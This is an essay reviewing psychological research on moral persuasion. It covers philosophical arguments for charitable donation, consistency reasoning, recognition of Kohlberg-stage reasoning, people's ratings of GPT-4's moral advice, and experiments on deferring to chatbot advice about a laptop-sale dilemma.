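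The argument, based on one of Singer's, was that people ought to prevent something bad when they can do so without sacrificing anything nearly as important, and that donating to an effective aid agency does this. People who read the argument gave about $4, the same as people who read about physics. The story was about Mamtha, a girl whose family had been freed from slavery in a sand mine with a charity's help. People who read the story gave about $1 more, and adding the argument to it made no detectable difference.

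Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, had more success with another version of Singer's argument. It added an evolutionary explanation of why people care more about a nearby child than a distant one, as a reason not to trust that feeling. Participants who read it offered to donate an average of $41.83 of a possible $100 prize, compared with $35.66 for people who read no appeal. The evidence is borderline because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which looks only for an increase, and their confidence interval just includes zero effect. An emotional appeal about a single child in need brought in an average of $45.51, not reliably more than the argument.

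Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman wondered whether the earlier arguments had failed because they were badly written, so they offered a $1,000 prize, half of it for charity, for one that persuaded people to donate. Their rules excluded stories, particular individuals and vivid emotional content. Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Contest Winner! A Philosophical Argument That Effectively Convinces Research Participants to Donate*, reports that about 100 people entered. The organisers tested 20 of the arguments and then retested the best five on new participants, which was important because the top five will owe some of their success to luck. All five did well again, with average donations between $3.32 and $3.98 out of $10, compared with $2.58 for people who read about physics.

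Singer and Matthew Lindauer wrote the winning entry. They explain that a $25 donation can prevent someone from going blind from trachoma, an eye infection common in poor countries. They then ask how much readers would pay to save their own child's sight, and argue that the suffering of a child in a poor country must matter more than a thousandth as much as their own child's. The entry's lead over the other four finalists was too small to be statistically reliable.

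Well-chosen arguments can therefore raise donations, but people may not be responding to the reasoning in them. In the preprint *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, Schwitzgebel, Kirstan Brodie and two colleagues report testing 90 of the submitted arguments on about 9,000 people. Writers of the more effective arguments tended to mention children, describe the specific impact of a donation, or emphasise that a small sum can do a lot of good. Answering objections, which a philosopher would usually count as a strength, did not seem to help much. These are only correlations, because each writer produced a whole argument and many of the features appeared together.

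Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025) test this more directly in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*. In their first experiment, a Singer-style argument and the bare results of an evaluation of a cash-transfer programme both raised donations, but a recipient's own story raised them most. They later changed the numbers in the evaluation, so that some people read about a highly effective programme and others about one that barely helped. Both groups gave roughly the same amount. If people had been weighing the evidence, those who read about the more effective programme should have given more.

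It is also hard to tell from a donation whether the donor's moral view has changed. Most people already think it is good to help blind children, and a text about them may remind readers of this in a way that a physics textbook does not. In *Engaging Charitable Giving*, Schwitzgebel, McVey and May (2022) therefore asked about attitudes as well as money. Across four experiments, people who read stories or certain arguments expressed more favourable attitudes to charitable giving. The effect seemed to depend on how much the text absorbed readers and engaged their emotions and imagination.

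### Treating like cases alike

In another of the finalist arguments, Adriano Mannino asks readers to imagine a red button that gives them $10 and exposes four children to a risk of malaria. A green button costs them $10 and protects four children from it. Mannino argues that anyone who would refuse to press the red button should press the green one, because pressing red and not pressing green both leave the reader with $10 and the children at risk.

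The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call this kind of thinking consistency reasoning. A person notices that she has judged two cases differently, can find no morally relevant difference between them, and revises whichever judgment seems harder to defend. Suppose Tom thinks that a buyer who has agreed to pay $200 for a laptop must not back out after finding a cheaper one. Anna asks why a seller may back out if a buyer may not. If Tom can't find a difference, and is more confident in his judgment about the buyer, he will conclude that he has to sell the laptop to his uncle. He can reach that conclusion without a general theory of promises and without taking Anna's word for it.

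In *A Better Ape* (2022), Kumar and Campbell argue that consistency reasoning helped bring about moral progress, including the abolition of slavery and the decline of homophobia. In their view, as people learned more about a group they had excluded, they found fewer differences that could justify treating its members worse. In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024), Rehren and Blunden examine the evidence for this claim and conclude that nobody yet knows whether moral reasoning causes moral progress.

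Much of the psychological evidence that Kumar and Campbell cite comes from trolley problems. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had people judge two kinds. In Push cases, such as Footbridge, the agent kills one person by direct physical contact as a means of saving five. In Switch cases, the death is a side effect and there is no such contact. People usually judge Push more harshly than Switch. But those who saw Push first rated Switch about half a point worse on a seven-point scale than those who saw Switch first. Campbell and Kumar suggest that people who had just condemned Push saw no relevant difference between the cases, and so became more critical of Switch.

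Rehren and Blunden reply that the experiments did not test for consistency reasoning and that other explanations fit the results. For example, people may read the second story in terms of the causal structure that stood out in the first. The effect is also small compared with the change from believing slavery is just to believing it is unjust. Trolley problems are also a poor guide to how people come to see members of another group as equals.

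An effect of order also seems an odd sign of good reasoning. Both groups saw both cases, so people who were looking for a consistent pair of verdicts should have reached much the same pair whichever case came first. Those who saw Switch first might have wanted to revise their verdict on it, but an experiment that records each verdict only once would not show this. Schwitzgebel and Cushman seem to regard such effects as a failing, since they called a later paper *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*.

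The charity arguments provide some evidence that does not depend on trolley problems. In *What Types of Argument Convince People to Donate to Charity?*, Schwitzgebel (2024) reports that he asked a graduate student, Jordan Jackson, to read all 90 arguments. Jackson found six that start from the reader's concern for people nearby and extend it to similar people far away. These raised an average of $3.85, compared with $3.38 for the rest. But six is very few, and they include the best-performing argument, which also mentioned children, specific hardships and the low cost of helping. The Transplant experiment by Horne and colleagues may be better evidence that people resolve moral conflicts without prompting, although the conflict in that experiment was between a verdict on a case and a general principle.

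Kumar and Campbell also try to show from history that access to accurate information improved in the same periods as moral attitudes did, and they argue that consistency reasoning best explains the connection. Rehren and Blunden object that the people who learned the facts may not be the people who changed their moral views. Even if they were, the moral change may have come first. For example, contact between groups is supposed to reduce prejudice by teaching people about one another, but people who have become less prejudiced are also more willing to seek contact. When contact does reduce prejudice, it seems to work mainly by lowering anxiety and increasing empathy, and less by increasing knowledge.

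These objections apply to the claim that large numbers of people reasoned their way to better views. Reasoning could also work indirectly, if a few people changed their minds for good reasons and the rest followed because of new laws, social pressure or the example of people they admired. Rehren and Blunden set this possibility aside. If that is what happened, most people who accepted the better view did so without working through the reasons for it.

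Small effects could still add up to a large change if people reasoned about an issue often and each shift lasted. Rehren and Blunden knew of no research that measured how often people reason about moral questions in everyday life, or that followed people long enough to see whether the resulting changes last. The classroom studies do not fill this gap. Oktar and colleagues measured students' views at the end of the course but not months later. The purchase records cover weeks or months, but even for students who did not see the video, researchers cannot use them to separate the effect of Rachels's article from that of the group discussion. To find out whether consistency reasoning has lasting effects, researchers would have to point out an inconsistency to some people and not to others who hold the same pair of verdicts, then question both groups again several months later.

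## Can people recognise moral reasoning that is better than their own?

In the 1960s, psychologists began scoring the reasons people gave for their moral verdicts, showing them reasons that were supposedly more advanced, and asking which they thought were best. This came closer to asking people whether another view was better than their own, a question the philosophy students at Princeton and Riverside didn't have to answer about the views they met in class.

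"More advanced" meant further along the six-stage scale of moral reasoning devised by the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. He interviewed people about dilemmas. In the best known, a man called Heinz has a wife who is dying of cancer. A druggist is charging $2,000 for a drug that might save her, and Heinz can raise only about half of that. The druggist won't lower the price or let him pay later, so Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug.

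Suppose Tom decides to sell the laptop to his uncle after all. At Stage 1, his reason might be that he would otherwise get into trouble, and at Stage 2, that his uncle may do him a favour one day. At Stage 3, he wants to be a good nephew, and at Stage 4, he thinks society depends on people honouring their agreements. Stage 5 reasoning concerns people's rights and the rules they could all agree to, while Stage 6 reasoning appeals to universal principles of justice.

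A stage describes the reasons someone gives for a verdict rather than the verdict itself. Crain (1985) explains in the textbook *Theories of Development* that most children at Stage 1 say Heinz was wrong to steal the drug because he will be punished. But a child who says that Heinz may steal it because "he won't get punished" is also at Stage 1. Researchers can therefore give people several reasons for the same verdict and ask which is best, so that nobody can choose a reason just because it supports the side they already favour.

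### Preferring arguments from the next stage up

James Rest, Elliot Turiel and Kohlberg published the first such experiment in 1969, and Rest published another in 1973. Stansell's *A Social Judgment-Involvement Investigation of Moral Development Theory* (1979) summarises the findings. Adolescents tried to paraphrase statements typical of each stage. They did best with statements at or below their own stage. Some could also paraphrase statements one stage above their own, but none could paraphrase those two stages above. They tended to prefer the highest-stage statement they could understand.

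So a girl who reasoned at Stage 3 might follow an argument about what society needs and think it better than one about being nice, even though she hadn't come up with it herself. If that is right, people can recognise reasoning that is somewhat better than their own, but not far better.

Lawrence Walker, Brian de Vries and Sheri Bichard argued in 1984 that the early studies had not covered all the stages and that the higher-stage statements might simply have been written in harder language. In their own experiment, people compared statements from five stages, two at a time. The researchers also interviewed each person to find their stage and checked which statements that person understood. People still valued the higher-stage statements more after the researchers allowed for difficult language.

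Stansell's earlier results from 100 American undergraduates were less encouraging. The students read three dilemmas, each followed by eight statements, and marked which ones they found acceptable or objectionable. Students at nearly every stage accepted most of the statements from Stage 3 upwards and rejected those from Stages 1 and 2. They did not particularly favour the stage just above their own. On the Heinz dilemma, the eleven Stage 3 students accepted more Stage 3 statements than Stage 4 ones.

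Stansell then gave some of the students advice from one stage below their own, one stage above or two stages above. On a dilemma about an escaped prisoner, students rated the higher-stage advice about six points better than the lower-stage advice, on a scale from 4 to 28. Their ratings did not differ reliably on the Heinz dilemma. Reading higher-stage advice also did not improve the students' own reasoning, and the largest average gain was in the group that got no advice. But each group had only ten students, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

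### Sorting reasons from simplistic to wise

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task* (Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden, 2001), involved 553 university students in the Netherlands and 196 school pupils in and near Moscow. Participants read a dilemma and nine reasons for the same action, taken from Kohlberg's scoring manual and covering Stages 1 to 5 and the steps in between. They sorted the reasons from "simplistic" to "wise", whether or not they agreed with the action. They did this three times, with reasons for Heinz to steal the drug, reasons for him not to, and reasons for keeping a promise.

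The researchers then calculated how closely each person's order matched Kohlberg's. The average correlation was 0.59 in one year group of students and 0.53 in the next, where 1 is a perfect match. It was 0.42 for the older Russian pupils, who were about 16, and 0.34 for the 14-year-olds. No other order fitted the rankings clearly better than Kohlberg's. Individuals varied widely, though, and only two of the 749 participants gave the same ranking all three times.

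The match was also much better at the bottom of the scale than at the top. On average, the university students distinguished each full stage from the next up to Stage 4, and the pupils did so up to Stage 3. Above those stages, the average rankings were more or less flat. Boom and colleagues had predicted this. In their view, people move to a new stage by seeing what is wrong with their old way of thinking, so they can criticise arguments from earlier stages but can't reliably rank those from stages above their own.

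This changes what the experiment shows about recognising better reasoning. Suppose Tom reasons at Stage 3. He will rank "you'll get into trouble" below "be a good nephew", because he has outgrown the first kind of reason. But if he is asked to rank reasons from Stages 3, 4 and 5, he will put them in almost any order. He can recognise reasoning worse than his own, which is useful, but Anna needs him to recognise reasoning that is better.

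McGeorge found similar evidence in a 1975 study that Stansell describes. The study used Rest's Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire in which people rate and rank reasons instead of producing them. People could fake a low score but not a high one. They apparently knew what less mature reasoning looked like but not what more mature reasoning would look like.

The evidence that people can recognise better moral reasoning only up to their own stage has weaknesses. When Boom and colleagues divided their participants by scores on a test of moral reasoning, those with higher scores followed Kohlberg's order further up the scale. But the lowest-scoring group had an average age of 15 and the highest-scoring group an average age of 23, so the researchers were probably comparing mainly Russian schoolchildren with Dutch students. These groups differ in many ways besides moral development, including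 how much they have practised reading abstract sentences. A flat average can also hide firm opinions. If half of the students are sure that Stage 4 reasons are wiser than Stage 5 reasons and the other half are sure of the reverse, the average will be the same as if nobody could tell them apart.

Other attempts to find the stages in people's ratings have had mixed results. In 1978, Mark Davison and two colleagues found the expected order in ratings from the Defining Issues Test. Epstein followed their procedure with 234 people in three age groups, including a more representative group of adults, and found no clear evidence of that order.

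It is also hard to say which reasoning is a person's own. Kohlberg's interviews gave people credit only for reasons they could put into words. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 2000) argues that people understand more than they can explain, and that this is one reason why interviewers so rarely found anyone at Stages 5 and 6. For *Moral Recognition Versus Spontaneous Production of Moral Reasoning* (1977), Stevens gave both the interview and Rest's questionnaire to people aged 15 to 72 and concluded that the two measure different things. So when the Stage 3 girl prefers a Stage 4 argument, she may have discovered a view better than hers, or she may have recognised a view she already held but could not express as well.

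### Do higher-stage arguments just sound better?

Arguments from the higher stages tend to mention justice, society and human dignity. People may prefer them because they sound impressive, particularly when an experimenter asks which statements are "wise". A student could sort all nine reasons by how high-minded they sound without believing that any of them is a good reason to act. The student would then be reporting what wise people are supposed to say, which resembles Hare's inverted commas.

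To deal with this, Walker and colleagues took the difficulty of the language into account. Boom and colleagues made the nine statements in each set roughly equal in length and checked that sentence complexity did not rise reliably with stage. Rest's questionnaire includes some statements that sound lofty but mean nothing, to catch people who choose by sound. These precautions make it unlikely that people were just choosing the longest or most complicated sentence. They do less to rule out a preference for noble words, because "respect her dignity" is as short and simple as "avoid a beating".

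McGeorge's result is some evidence against the objection. If people could get a high score by choosing whatever sounded noblest, those trying to look morally mature should have managed it. But perhaps they were already choosing the noblest-sounding statements when they answered normally, in which case trying harder would not have helped.

A deeper objection is that Kohlberg's ranking is itself a moral claim. Someone who thinks that loyalty to family matters more than abstract rights may understand Stages 3 and 5 perfectly well, but will not agree that Stage 5 is an improvement. In his 1971 talk *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education*, Kohlberg claims that people in every culture take the same steps towards moral maturity, and that basic values differ largely because people have reached different points along the way. Even if he was right about the steps, it would not follow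 that the later ones are better, since people also tend to change for the worse as they age, for example by becoming more forgetful.

Nicholas Emler and his colleagues have made a political version of this objection, arguing that the difference between Stages 4 and 5 is really a difference between conservatives and liberals. Boom and colleagues concede that they can't fully rule this out for the higher stages. A political difference would explain why their participants agreed about the bottom of the scale but not the top, since hardly anyone admires a person who keeps promises only to escape punishment, while plenty of sensible people disagree about law and order.

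One reply is that a higher stage keeps what was important in the stage below and adds something that was missing. Tom at Stage 4 still cares about his uncle, but he also sees why he should deal honestly with strangers. Klingefjord and colleagues use a similar definition of a wiser value, in which someone who has learned the new value no longer needs the old one. The reply is good for any step where it is true, but someone has to show that for each step, and a conservative could fairly ask what Stage 5 has kept of his respect for authority.

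Another reply applies John Stuart Mill's test for pleasures to arguments. Mill thought that if people who know two pleasures well prefer one, it is the better pleasure. Similarly, if nearly all the people who understand both Stage 3 and Stage 4 reasoning prefer Stage 4, that is some evidence that Stage 4 is better. The sorting experiment supports this argument up to about Stage 4, but can't support it for Stage 5, where the average rankings stop rising.

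Rest and colleagues eventually gave up much of Kohlberg's scheme. They replaced his six stages with three broader ways of thinking, based on personal interests, on maintaining a society's norms, and on ideals that people can share and scrutinise. They no longer assume that every culture develops in the same way, but they still hold that later thinking is philosophically better. By their definition, someone who believes that God's will is not open to scrutiny cannot be in the most advanced group. That may be right, but it is a claim about ethics that no sorting task could establish.

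They also recall the experience of Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who served on an American commission on research with human subjects. Its eleven members could agree about particular cases but not about which principles justified their verdicts. If people can agree on a verdict while disagreeing about the best reason for it, a ranking of reasons will often be more controversial than the verdicts themselves.

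### Good arguments for the side people reject

Someone who recognises a better argument may still not change her view of what should be done. In the sorting task, recognising one was unlikely to change that view, because all nine reasons supported the same action.

Nisan and Koriat (1989), in *Moral justification of acts judged to be morally right...*, looked for a connection between the quality of people's arguments and their choices. They asked 49 high-school pupils, aged 16 and 17, what was right in a series of dilemmas, including Heinz's. Four weeks later, the pupils reread eight of the dilemmas, this time with the main character's decision included, and had to write the best justification they could for it. In half of the stories the character had made the choice the pupil thought right, and in the other half the opposite choice. Two graduate students who did not know the pupils' own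 choices scored the justifications by stage.

The pupils wrote better justifications for the choices they agreed with. These justifications scored 336 on average, compared with 313 for the choices they had rejected, on a scale where each stage is worth 100 points. The difference appeared in seven of the eight dilemmas, but it was only about a quarter of a stage.

Nisan and Koriat think this is because people compare the arguments they can find for each side and choose the side with the best one. They admit that the pupils may instead have tried harder when defending a choice they liked. They answer that pupils who tried harder must still have had some sense of which arguments were better, and would probably have used it when choosing too. This is not very convincing. A pupil who is keen to defend a choice, much like the lawyer in Haidt's account of moral dumbfounding, will write more carefully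 and think of more considerations, and may score higher without ever having weighed one side against the other.

Another result suggests that the quality of an argument often does not determine which option people choose. In every dilemma, pupils gave higher-stage justifications for one option than for the other, whether or not they favoured that option. Yet on average only 55 per cent of the pupils had chosen it. In five of the eight dilemmas, among pupils who had rejected that option, those who had to defend it wrote better justifications than those who defended their own choice. Some of these comparisons involve only a few pupils, so the details are unreliable.

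De Vries and Walker found something similar in 1986 with capital punishment. Arguments against it scored higher than arguments for it, even when its supporters wrote both. Perhaps the supporters had better arguments against their position than for it and kept it anyway. But we would also expect this result if Kohlberg's scoring favours liberal conclusions, as Emler thinks. We can't use the scores to decide between these explanations because they come from the disputed scale, and nobody asked the supporters which of their arguments they found better.

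People may also agree with an argument and its verdict but not act on them. Kohlberg mentions a national survey in which 75 per cent of American adults said it was wrong for Heinz to steal, though most said they might do it.

### Rating a chatbot's reasons above a person's

Interest in these judgements has revived because AI systems can now write moral arguments on demand. Researchers can show people an answer from a person and one from a model, and ask which is better. They no longer need a theory of moral stages to find an argument that people may think is better than most.

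In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni and colleagues, 2024), a representative sample of 299 American adults rated moral evaluations by people and by OpenAI's GPT-4 without knowing which was which. They rated GPT-4's reasoning higher on almost every measure, including how virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy it seemed. After being told that some of the answers came from a computer, participants identified these more often than chance. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognised GPT-4's answers because the answers seemed too good.

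Dillion and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, found that people preferred moral explanations from OpenAI's models to those of ordinary Americans. They also asked 900 people to rate advice from GPT-4o and from *The Ethicist*, a New York Times column in which a philosopher answers readers' moral questions. The raters found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 and GPT-4o with much more capable models, so these results are probably a poor guide to how people would rate the best AI advice today.

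The objection about high-minded language applies even more strongly here. Chatbots write fluently, organise their answers neatly and usually acknowledge both sides. A hurried volunteer may have an equally good reason but put it in one blunt sentence. Raters might then prefer the chatbot's answer for its tone and presentation. They could tell the chatbot's answers from the human ones to some extent, so the two did differ noticeably.

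Researchers could test this by building on Boom and colleagues' precautions. They could first match the answers for length, then have an editor rewrite the volunteer's argument in the chatbot's style, and vice versa, without adding or removing any reasons. If the ratings followed the style, people had been judging the prose, but the objection would fail if the ratings followed the reasons. The results might well be mixed, because making an argument clearer arguably makes it better. Tact is also part of good advice, though it is not evidence that a verdict is correct.

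Studies also need to control for the verdict. A rater who thinks Heinz should steal the drug will probably prefer an answer that says so, regardless of its reasoning. Kohlberg's followers dealt with this by giving people several reasons for the same action, and this method would also work with chatbots.

Even a perfectly controlled version would lack the comparison that matters most here, because the raters compared other people's answers with a model's and never compared either with their own. A woman who thinks GPT-4o reasons better than the average American may, like many people, also think that she is well above average, so she can rate GPT-4o highly without accepting that it reasons better than she does. The older experiments come a little closer because they compared arguments from a person's own stage with arguments from other stages. But a psychologist had chosen those arguments,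 and participants had no reason to think of any of them as their own.

### Judging one's own argument without knowing it

The simplest remedy would be to show Tom his own argument next to Anna's and ask which is better. He would probably favour his own. As with the ratings that Stanley and colleagues collected, this could be bias or a sincere preference. An experimenter can tell which only if Tom judges his own argument without knowing it is his.

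In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche and colleagues (2016) asked participants to solve a series of logic problems and give an argument for each answer. Participants then evaluated what they thought were other people's arguments about the same problems, but one of the arguments was their own. Among those who did not notice this, 56 per cent in one experiment and 58 per cent in another rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier.

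When their own arguments were disguised as someone else's, participants rejected them more often if the answer was wrong than if it was right. The disguise therefore made them better judges, not simply more hostile to strangers. This suggests that many people can already see what is wrong with their reasoning, but don't use that ability on arguments they regard as their own.

Moral arguments may work differently. Trouche and colleagues could check whether people were rejecting bad arguments or arguments in general, because a logic problem has a correct answer. Nobody has a correct answer to check against in the laptop case. People may also care more about a moral verdict than about a logic problem, and be more likely to remember what they said.

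Memory might be less of an obstacle than it seems. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a trick questionnaire to reverse some of the moral opinions people had just marked. When asked to explain their answers, participants didn't notice most of the reversals, and 69 per cent missed at least one of two. Many argued coherently for the opposite of their original answers. This is nearly the reverse of Trouche's experiment, because people defended a view that was not theirs after being led to believe it was. The study doesn't show which view they thought was better, since they never compared the two.

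In a moral version of Trouche's experiment, Tom would write down his verdict on the laptop and his reasons. Some time later he would read his reasons, reworded and under a stranger's name, beside Anna's reasons in the same style, and say which were better. Other participants would make the same comparison with their own reasons correctly labelled, to show how much it matters whether people know the reasons are theirs. If Tom preferred Anna's reasons, the experimenter would tell him that the other reasons were his and ask whether he still thought hers were better. He might take back his judgement, stand by it and change his mind about the laptop, or stand by it and still sell the laptop online.

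## Do people follow the reasons or defer to the adviser?

Tom might also accept Anna's view by deferring to her, without comparing her reasons with his. Philosophers disagree about whether there is anything wrong with moral deference. Psychologists have recently begun to test how readily people defer, mostly by giving them advice from a chatbot.

### What is odd about taking someone's word for it?

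In a much-discussed example from Hills (2009), Eleanor likes meat but has begun to suspect that eating it may be wrong. Instead of working the question out, she asks a friend, who says that it is wrong. The friend is usually reliable, so Eleanor believes her. Many philosophers find this odd, though they wouldn't find it odd if Eleanor took the friend's word about whether it was raining. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Robert Howell (2014) imagines an app that answers moral questions the way Google Maps answers questions about streets. He thinks there is something wrong with using the app and asks what it is.

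Sarah McGrath has pointed out that anyone who believes in moral facts should find it puzzling that moral deference seems strange. If some of these facts are hard to discover, some people should be better at discovering them, and deferring to those people should be no stranger than deferring to a geographer.

Hills accepts that deferring on moral questions is troubling partly because nobody knows who the moral experts are. But she points out that people's doubts about moral reliability should extend to their own judgement, and yet they still feel that they ought to think the matter through themselves. In her view, Eleanor lacks an understanding of why eating meat is wrong. Kant described a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of self-interest, and so does the right thing without deserving moral credit. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him it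 was right. He means well, but he doesn't choose the action for the reasons that make it right.

Howell's explanation is about character. He accepts that people can gain moral knowledge by deferring, but thinks that a virtuous person's beliefs, feelings and motives fit together. Someone who takes a friend's word that he should give to the needy may know that he should, yet feel no inclination to give. Hills replies that people can be just as unmoved by a moral belief they reached on their own, and that trusting a reliable friend may be a first step towards a better character. Howell allows that people should perhaps almost always defer when they could not otherwise learn a moral fact without substantial sacrifice. He claims only that it would have been better to learn it without deferring.

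### When deferring is sensible

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that there is no general problem with moral deference, because people rely on one another's moral judgement all the time. In one example, a couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding. They know how the parents would react, but not whether the request would be fair. Because they also stand to gain from it, they ask a friend whose judgement they trust. Thinking harder might make things worse, because they could talk themselves out of the friend's answer. Tom is in a similar position, since he has $100 at stake.

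Sliwa's other reason for deferring is that some people are better at making moral distinctions. She compares this skill to reading X-rays, which takes practice. Someone who grew up with many siblings, for instance, may be quicker to notice unfairness.

On her account, Eleanor's mistake was to rely on one friend about a controversial question, when another friend, just as reliable in general, might have said that eating meat is fine. Similarly, if experts disagree about whether a painting is a Monet, its owner can't settle the matter by asking one of them. This explains well why Eleanor shouldn't be confident, but it doesn't show that she would do better by thinking the question through, since equally thoughtful people who do that also disagree. It also limits Sliwa's defence, because her best cases are about applying a norm that everyone involved already accepts, such as fairness, whereas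 many moral disputes are more like the one about meat.

David Enoch defends deference more strongly in *Moral Deference*. He argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal. If Tom has good grounds to think that Anna judges such cases better than he does, he needlessly risks wronging his uncle by relying on his own judgement. Enoch concludes that deferring to a moral expert is sometimes required, and even admirable, though he agrees that there is something fishy about it.

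The two sides are closer than they first appear. Hills thinks that people with poor judgement may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do, and then do it. In *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, Lee, Robson and Sinclair explore the view that people should never form a moral judgement on someone's say-so, but may sometimes revise one. On this view, Anna's disagreement is no evidence about promises, but it may be evidence that Tom has reasoned badly. He could reasonably become less sure that he may sell online, even if he can't see what is wrong with his argument.

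### What other people think of Eleanor

Philosophers in this debate usually start from the claim that moral deference seems wrong, but until recently nobody had checked whether it seems wrong to other people. Andow (2019), in *Why don't we trust moral testimony?*, asked 301 people about believing something solely because a friend says so. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated the legitimacy of doing this at −32 when the friend said that an action was immoral and at −1 when the friend said that a painting was large. They rated a friend's word and first-hand experience about equally as ways of knowing a painting's size (47 and 46), but for knowing that an action was immoral, they rated the friend's word at −22 and first-hand experience at 37.

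People who thought that disagreement was common on a topic tended to find deference on it less legitimate, as did people who thought that lying and pretence were common. Each of these beliefs statistically accounted for about a third of the difference in legitimacy between morality and size, which fits Sliwa's diagnosis fairly well, but for hardly any of the difference in knowledge. The questions also gave people little to go on, because the friend in them simply called some unspecified action immoral.

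Brick (2024), in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, tested how people react to Eleanor's case. Participants read that she became a vegetarian either on her friend's word or after thinking the matter through. In the larger of two experiments, with about 900 people, they felt less positive about Eleanor if she deferred (4.1 against 4.8 on a seven-point scale) and agreed less that she was being true to herself (3.6 against 5.1). When the question was how to cook meat, they felt equally positive about her whether she deferred or looked into it. Brick suggests that people dislike moral deference partly because it seems inauthentic to them.

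The wording may have exaggerated the contrast. Participants read that Eleanor asked her friend about the ethics of meat "rather than thinking further", but the cooking story had no such phrase. Some of them may have rated her lower because she seemed lazy. Even so, participants were on average neutral about the Eleanor who deferred (4 was the neutral rating) and mildly admired the one who thought for herself. This is close to Howell's view that deference is less than ideal.

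### Advice about the laptop

People may disapprove of deferring and still do it. Landes and colleagues tested for deference in three experiments in the United Kingdom, using the laptop dilemma and others like it. In the first, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas before giving their verdicts. The selfish advice about the laptop mentioned what an extra $100 could pay for and predicted that the uncle would understand. The altruistic advice was about trust and integrity. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some participants were told it came from Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy.

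On the 100-point slider, people who read selfish advice gave verdicts about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. Attributing the advice to a philosopher rather than GPT-4o made no detectable difference to the verdicts, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable. Nobody gave a verdict before reading the advice, so the experiment can't show which kind of advice had more effect.

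Other researchers have also found that it matters little whether the adviser is human. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies, with 1,925 people in total, in which advice from ChatGPT had effects similar to advice from an expert, though neither influenced every decision. *Robots in the moral loop* describes an experiment in which military cadets became more willing to minimise overall deaths after an adviser recommended it, and a robot's advice changed their willingness about as much as a human's.

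If people defer to advisers they trust, a bad adviser should persuade them less. Landes and colleagues tested this with 490 people, who first gave a verdict on the laptop or on a similar dilemma about a used car. They then tried a chatbot called AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o instructed to be either useful or useless. When one person asked the useless version about teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useful version's advice at 38 and the useless version's at −33.

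Everyone then read a sensible-looking piece of advice from the first experiment, supposedly by AdviceAI, and gave a second verdict. The selfish advice moved people by about 18 points whichever version of AdviceAI they had used. The altruistic advice moved them by about 6 points if AdviceAI had been useful and 11 if it had been useless, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This looks like evidence that people follow reasons, since a bad adviser can still give a good reason. But people might also follow any advice that looks sensible without really weighing it. To test which explanation was right, Landes and colleagues recruited another 663 people, gave them all the useful AdviceAI, and had it recommend the selfish option. One group read the same reasons as before. Another read only the recommendation, followed by a restatement of the dilemma to make it equally long. A third read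 absurd reasons, such as that a laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated if it sold for only $200.

The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and the one with good reasons did not move them reliably further. The one with absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to one piece of advice at a time, as long as it "seems good enough". They compare this to how people check a chatbot's code for obvious errors and then try it. But participants largely reported that the advice had not affected their answer, and rejected the idea that AdviceAI's recommendation was itself a reason to change it.

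### Did the reasons really make no difference?

The evidence that good reasons added nothing is weaker than it sounds. Together, the people who read good reasons and those who read none moved 8.4 points on average. Those who read none moved about 7, so those who read good reasons must have moved about 10. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 point in favour of the bare recommendation to about 7 points in favour of the reasons. At the upper end, adding reasons would about double the effect of the advice.

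The group given the bare recommendation had also read the main reason for selling online, which is the extra money. The recommendation advised them to choose the option "where you sell the laptop for more money", and the restatement ended by describing the $300 offer as a new opportunity. Participants also knew about the money before they used AdviceAI, and probably didn't need to be told that $100 is useful. A better test would use a reason that most people accept once they hear it but seldom think of themselves.

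The "good" reasons may not have been very good either. In the first experiment, people rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice. Participants in the last experiment may have considered the selfish reasons and given them little weight, which would still be responding to reasons. They did, however, agree more that AdviceAI had given good reasons for its recommendation when it offered these than when it offered none.

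That experiment used only selfish advice, so its results may not apply to Anna's side of the argument. People tempted by $100 may want permission more than an argument, and a recommendation gives them permission. People advised to keep the promise would have to give up the money, so they may want to know why. Landes and colleagues chose selfish advice because it had produced larger changes before, which is sensible if the aim is to detect an effect.

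Even so, the bare recommendation moved people, and anyone who thinks people respond only to reasons has to explain why. Perhaps the restatement made the money more prominent. A group that read the restatement without the recommendation would have tested this. Without such a group, it is also hard to say how much the absurd reasons actively put people off, though they clearly did worse than the bare recommendation, by about 14 points. The researchers had not predicted that absurd reasons would backfire, and they advise caution about this finding.

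Combining the last two experiments would also be worthwhile. The version of AdviceAI that had recommended potted plants would give a recommendation about the laptop without reasons. If people check only the advice in front of them, they should follow this version as readily as the useful one. If they follow it less readily, an adviser's record matters when there are no reasons to judge.

### Pushing the man because an adviser said so

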